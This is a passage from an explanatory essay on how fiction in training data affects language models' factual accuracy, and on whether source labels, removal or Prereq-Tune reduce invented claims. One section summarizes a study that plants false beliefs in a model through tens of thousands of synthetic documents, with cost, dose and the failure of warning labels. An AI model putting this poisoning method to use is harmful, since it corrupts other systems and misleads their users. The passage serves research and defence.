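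| Invented text, Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% |

The model trained with Prereq-Tune wrote shorter biographies, which explains part of the improvement. Another method, which finetunes only on well-known people, got 41.2% of its claims right while making about as many claims as Prereq-Tune, so the advantage at equal length is closer to four percentage points than thirteen. Compared with ordinary finetuning on real text, Prereq-Tune still raised the number of correct claims per biography from about 6.8 to 7.2 and cut false claims from about 14.0 to 8.8, as estimated by multiplying the averages.

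The skill LoRA also seems to have learned very little about the invented people. Without a knowledge LoRA, the model answered 4.0% of questions about them correctly, compared with 3.9% for a model never trained on them and 58.0% for one finetuned on them directly. In another test, two knowledge LoRAs described the same invented person differently, one as an astrophysicist and the other as an architect. On questions about such people, the model's answer matched the LoRA in use about 95% of the time.

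These results show that invented text does not always make a model less factual. The same invented biographies cut accuracy by more than half with one training method and raised it by more than a third with another. Adding more invented examples improved the results with Prereq-Tune but worsened them when its first stage was left out. The effect depended on whether the model had learned the facts before it had to write them down.

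This doesn't show that novels are harmless in pretraining. The invented biographies were short and plain, and their subjects were chosen not to match real people, whereas a novel may contradict the historical record. The experiments also started from a model that had already been trained on a large corpus. After Prereq-Tune, more than half of the model's claims in biographies were still wrong. A version that trained the model to decline questions it couldn't answer did so for 85.6% of them, barely more than the 85.3% achieved with an existing method.

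Still, separating knowledge from skill suits the insulin story better than separating fact from fiction, because writing the story takes storytelling skill from novels and medical knowledge from nonfiction. A developer could try training one LoRA on the characters and events of some novels, training a second to write the scenes with the first in place, and then discarding the first. Liu and colleagues did not try anything like this, and the second LoRA might also learn some of the plots, because a novel contains far more invented detail than a short biography.

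## Keeping one model and labelling the fiction

A developer can also train a single model on all the text and label each document as fiction or nonfiction. This avoids the losses from removing fiction and the difficulty of combining two models afterwards. It reduces invented facts only if the model learns to treat text differently depending on its label, and the relevant experiments have had mixed results.

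### How a source label works

A source label is usually a short piece of text in front of each document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, use the letters "URL" and the domain name of the website that the document came from. The model reads the label first, but the training program leaves the label's own tokens out of the loss, which becomes the average of

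−log₂ p(next token | label, the tokens before it)

over the document alone. The model doesn't have to predict the label, only to use it. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that training on the label's tokens as well made the model slightly worse.

Without a label, the model has to infer the genre from the preceding words. As a simplification, its prediction is

p(next token) = q × p_fiction(next token) + (1 − q) × p_nonfiction(next token),

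where q is how probable the words so far make it that the text is fiction. Suppose a user asks which woman commanded a British frigate in the Napoleonic Wars, and the wording is romantic enough to make q 0.2. If the invented captain's name has a probability of 60% in fiction and 1% in nonfiction, the model gives it 12.8% overall. With a nonfiction label that the model fully respects, q is zero and the name's probability falls to 1%. The label does nothing for the Victorian engineer's missing birthday, because the model would be guessing in either genre.

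When the model is in use, the operator can supply a label or leave it out. Without labels, a model trained only on labelled documents can perform worse than an ordinary model. One that Gao and colleagues trained this way averaged 50.3% on ten tests without labels, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. They fixed this with a "cooldown", in which the last 10% of training uses unlabelled documents.

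*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) splits documents that are too long for one training window and attaches the label to each piece, except for a random tenth of the pieces.

### Article titles as labels

Gao and colleagues trace the idea of labelling training documents to CTRL, a language model from 2019. Its developers put a code for the source before each document, so that users could choose a style by supplying the code. Other researchers did the same with dates and languages.

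Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) used a related method to try to improve factual accuracy in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They took a 1.3-billion-parameter model already pretrained on a mixed corpus and trained it further on Wikipedia. In one version, they put the article's title before every sentence, because a model learns little from a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" once the training program has separated it from the name.

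They then had each model continue factual sentences. They counted the share of names in the output that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, and used a classifier to estimate how many continuations Wikipedia supported outright.

| Further training | Names not in the article | Continuations supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia with titles | 34.4% | 4.2% |
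| Wikipedia with titles, loss on the second half of each sentence only | 31.6% | 7.6% |

Training on Wikipedia alone changed almost nothing, which is evidence against the idea that training on purely factual text at a late stage will make a model trained on both fiction and nonfiction factual. Adding the titles to the same articles cut the errors by a third.

But a title, unlike a genre label, identifies who "he" is when the sentence doesn't. It probably also teaches the model to stay on one subject, which by itself lowers the error count because fewer stray names appear. When Lee and colleagues used a less random way of choosing words, adding titles cut name errors from the original model's 42.1% to 27.6%, but the share of supported continuations also fell, from 10.1% to 8.7%. The experiment shows that a few words of context can change what a model learns from a text, but not that a model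 can learn to keep fiction out of its answers.

### Labels and room for facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of made-up people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models on them from scratch. They used the loss to calculate how many bits each model had learned. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, compared with about one for models trained on each fact 100 times.

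Next, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, far too many for the model to learn much about any of them. Each useful fact still appeared the same number of times, so training became eight times as long. In some runs, they also put a special token at the start of every useful biography. The last column below compares each model's capacity for useful facts with that of a model trained with 100 exposures per fact and no junk.

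| Other text in the corpus | Marker on useful text | Exposures per useful fact | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 1 |
| Junk | No | 100 | 0.05 |
| Junk | No | 300 | 0.33 |
| Junk | No | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Junk | Yes | 100 | 0.5 |
| Junk | Yes | 300 | 1 |
| Biographies of the same 1,000 people, repeated | No | 100 | 1 |

Each biography holds about 48 bits, not counting the name. A model with 100 million parameters would therefore store roughly two million people from clean text, 100,000 with junk, and a million with junk and the marker. The training included no explanation of the marker. Presumably the model learned that marked biographies repeat, so storing them lowers the loss, while storing the others wastes capacity.

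This is a large effect, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test ordinary fiction. They invented the people in both the useful and the junk biographies, so the experiment is about how much a model can store rather than what is true. Only the marker distinguishes their useful biographies from the junk, whereas a novel rarely looks like an encyclopedia. Junk also made up 87.5% of their text, while fiction makes up a few per cent of text on the web.

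The last row of the table may be the best guide to how famous fiction affects a model. Text about Harry Potter repeats the same few hundred facts many times, and repetitive text like this did not harm the models. Text about the thousands of minor characters who each appear in one fan story is more like the junk. Marking the junk instead of the useful text also worked, so a developer might need to label only the fan fiction archives.

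### Labelling the web by address

Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web pages by training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, with each document's domain name placed in front of it for the first 90% of training. The model averaged 56.7% on the ten tests, one point above an ordinary model trained without the domain names and equal to an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. They ran each comparison only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with different text, the average varied by only about 0.1 points. The labels also improved results at three other model sizes and on two other corpora.

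The labels also provided a way to control the model. The table compares the same model's scores when the question had nothing in front of it and when it followed the domain name of a real website. The model saw no worked examples in either case.

| Label in front of the question | Easy science | Harder science | Everyday knowledge | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
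| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Each test has about a thousand questions, so the six-point gain on everyday knowledge is too large to be noise, though the one-point gain on easy science may well be. The choice of label therefore changes how accurately the same model answers, and a nonfiction label would rely on this effect. Invented domain names also worked. With a made-up quiz site for each test and five worked examples per question, the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the same names had little effect on the ordinary model.

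All of these tests are multiple-choice, so none measures confabulation. The closest is TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and its results are inconsistent. Labels raised the scores of all three 1.6-billion-parameter models by 2.2 to 7.5 points, but lowered scores at the three other sizes by up to 1.7 points.

Gao and colleagues didn't isolate fiction either, though their corpus contained plenty of it. Fanfiction.net was the fifth most common domain, with 0.148% of all documents, more than half of Wikipedia's share. The model was therefore trained on many amateur stories labelled with that site's name. The models are public, so anyone could put either site's name before the same factual questions and compare the answers, but no one seems to have published the result.

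It isn't obvious that a label with only two values would do as much as a domain name. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%, so the benefit came from grouping related documents and not from the meaning of the names. Fan and colleagues found that the groups have to be small. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged nine tests:

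| Label before the document | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% |
| One of 576 fixed combinations of topic and format | 46.7% |
| Quality score in steps of a tenth | 47.3% |
| Quality score in whole numbers | 46.6% |

A fiction label has only two categories, so it won't speed up learning if 576 categories are too coarse to do so. But its purpose is to control the model's output, and Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed topic and format labels did that better than domain names. A developer could use both the web address, to make learning more efficient, and the genre, to control output. The evidence on combining labels is discouraging so far, since a model given both web addresses and fine-grained quality scores did no better than one with no labels.

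Training with labels may also make a model perform worse when they are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring that structure from a short prompt, and about as good with a longer one. Most questions to a chatbot are short, so if the same holds for genre, a model trained with labels might confuse fact and fiction more often when the operator leaves the label out.

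### Training on documents marked as false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to plant false beliefs in a model, tested whether a model believes what it reads under an unfavourable label. None of the experiments above tested this. In the study, a model believes a claim, roughly, if it states the claim when asked, relies on it in related tasks and defends it when challenged.

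Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false claims of varying plausibility. One of the least plausible was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A subtler one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model already trained as an assistant, on the mixture.

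Belief in the claims typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. At about 500 tokens each, those documents total one to five million tokens, or the length of 10 to 50 novels. The least plausible claims needed more documents. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already shown that models learn invented events from unmarked documents. Slocum and colleagues added warnings. In one version, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, a longer preamble also identified which parts were false. Both weakened belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models cited the warning and answered that the document was false.

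Telling the model to pretend worked better, but the format mattered:

| What the training text contained | Least plausible claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a warning | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
| Chats with a warning | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | No belief | Weaker on some tests |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend | No belief | No belief |

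In the chats, the instruction was in the system prompt, the text an operator places before a conversation. It listed the false claims, labelled them as false and told the model to act as if they were true. Slocum and colleagues then removed the instruction and tested the model normally. They suggest that training had changed a part of the model used for role-play but had not changed its ordinary answers.

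A more mundane explanation is that the model could copy the false claims from the system prompt, so it didn't have to store them as much. Copying can't fully explain the result, because the longer warnings also summarized the claims and didn't protect the model. But the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The standard method in *Believe It or Not* includes something very close to a source label. Slocum and colleagues put the same meaningless tag before every synthetic document, excluded it from the loss, and left the web pages untagged. This made the model much less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but it still gave the false answer when asked about the subject directly, even without the tag.

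This pattern is discouraging for labelling a novelist's inventions. Warnings helped only with claims that contradicted facts the model had already learned well, which a model is unlikely to get wrong anyway. An invented frigate captain is the kind of plausible claim that the model learned despite the warnings. The study of internal representations by Dies and colleagues fits this too, since plausible inventions lay much closer to true statements than famous fiction did.

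### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li measured whether labels help a model learn from good text, as did Gao and colleagues. Neither team checked whether the contents of the less reliable text turned up in unlabelled answers. A label could help the model learn from good text without keeping the less reliable content out of those answers.

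The results also differ in timing, since the favourable ones come from pretraining and the unfavourable ones from finetuning. A model that sees a label from the start has billions of tokens from which to learn what it means. Nutter and colleagues' results also suggest that training on invented reports does less damage before post-training than after it. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction to pretend worked in the same kind of late finetuning where the warnings failed.

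Novels also differ from documents written to persuade, because a novelist usually mentions an invented fact in passing. Slocum and colleagues found that documents implanted a claim best when they stated it directly and were consistent with one another. A single historical romance is therefore much less likely to implant a false claim than 10,000 textbook passages about methane and concrete. This is a reason to worry less about fiction, labelled or not, but it doesn't explain why the warnings had so little effect on the persuasive documents.

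The most plausible explanation is that the training data had too little to contrast with the documents that carried warnings, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. Each finetuning run covered one claim, and every document about that claim carried the warning. Few if any of the ordinary web pages would have mentioned Roman concrete, let alone denied that it absorbs methane. The model could lower its loss by treating the claim as true everywhere, and nothing in the new text penalized this.

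A labelled corpus is different when both kinds of text cover the same subject. Suppose histories under the nonfiction label date a battle to 1805, and novels under the fiction label move it to 1807. A model can predict both well only if it makes the date depend on the label. The pretending chats fit this explanation, because an assistant has already been trained on many conversations in which it plays a part and many more in which it doesn't, so it has already learned to distinguish them.

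If this is right, labels should work well for battles that novelists have moved and badly for characters whom no nonfiction text mentions. The frigate captain falls somewhere between, because no history book says that the captain didn't exist, but book reviews labelled as nonfiction may call the captain a character.

Evidence on whether models judge documents by their source is also mixed. According to Slocum and colleagues, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggests that models can learn during training to trust documents that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented people and institutions in their own documents with well-known ones, or removed them all, and saw no clear difference in the models' belief. But the models again had no way to learn from these documents which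 sources were more reliable, because a famous university and an unknown one would have supported the same claim.

A researcher could test the explanation cheaply by repeating the finetuning with 40,000 false documents labelled as fiction and 40,000 accurate ones on the same subject labelled as nonfiction, then asking questions under each label and under none. At $80 per set, the text for one claim would cost $160. The test should include questions asked under the nonfiction label because *Believe It or Not* had no equivalent, and its models answered with the warning removed and nothing in its place.

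### Labelling compared with removal

Labelling and removal need the same classifier, but its mistakes have different consequences in each case. In the earlier example, 4% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is fiction and the classifier is 98% accurate. The figures are in billions of tokens.

| | Removal | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in training | 9,416 | 10,000 |
| Nonfiction taken for fiction | 192, lost | 192, kept under the wrong label |
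| Fiction taken for nonfiction | 8 | 8 |

Labelling keeps the 192 billion tokens of memoirs, essays and other nonfiction that a filter would discard, but a third of the text labelled fiction would then be nonfiction. The label would come to mean something like "personal or narrative writing", and a model answering under the nonfiction label might make less use of facts from a mislabelled memoir. A developer could reduce this problem by labelling each document with the classifier's estimate in steps of a tenth, as Fan and colleagues did with quality scores. A memoir might get a six and a fantasy novel a ten.

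The 8 billion tokens of unrecognized fiction are equally harmful under both methods, and they matter most for rare subjects. If one of a dozen romances about the frigate captain goes unrecognized, it may be the only text treated as nonfiction that describes the captain's career. Five million tokens, about 0.06% of the 8 billion, were enough to implant a plausible claim, but that set was concentrated, and it is unlikely that enough novels would agree on one invention to match it.

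Adding a ten-token label to every 2,048-token piece of text lengthens the training data by only about 0.5%. Most web corpora already include domain names, whereas detailed labels written by a language model can take a lot of computation to produce. Gao and colleagues spent about 1,500 GPU-hours generating short topic labels, as much as they spent training the model, and the labels worked no better than domain names. A developer who labels novels instead of removing them also still faces any licence fees and legal risks they carry.

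The bigger disadvantage is that a label has to keep working after training. Gao and colleagues didn't study how post-training affects it, and a finished assistant goes through a great deal of post-training. Removing the fiction avoids this problem, because a story the model was never trained on can't leak into an answer, whatever the user types.

Training on labelled fiction gives a model examples of what fiction looks like, which should help it recognize a horror story written as an official report when a search feature finds one. Fan and colleagues tried putting labels after the document and training the model to predict them. When the labels described topic and format in free wording, this raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%, the same gain as putting them in front. A model trained this way to predict a fiction label could check whether a retrieved page is fiction before summarizing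 it as fact.

Labelling also lets one model learn from both the novels and the medical textbooks, and the insulin story needs both. But the operator still has to choose a label. Under the fiction label, a model that has learned the distinction too well may give the dose a novelist would give. A separate label for accurate fiction might help, but someone would have to find enough carefully researched stories for training.

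A developer could also combine the two methods by removing the stories for which labels work least well and labelling the rest. If labels depend on contrast between fiction and nonfiction, those will be stories about living people who rarely appear in the news, because there is little nonfiction about them to contrast with the invented marriages and illnesses. These stories are a small part of the fan fiction archives, and the archives' tags name the people in them.
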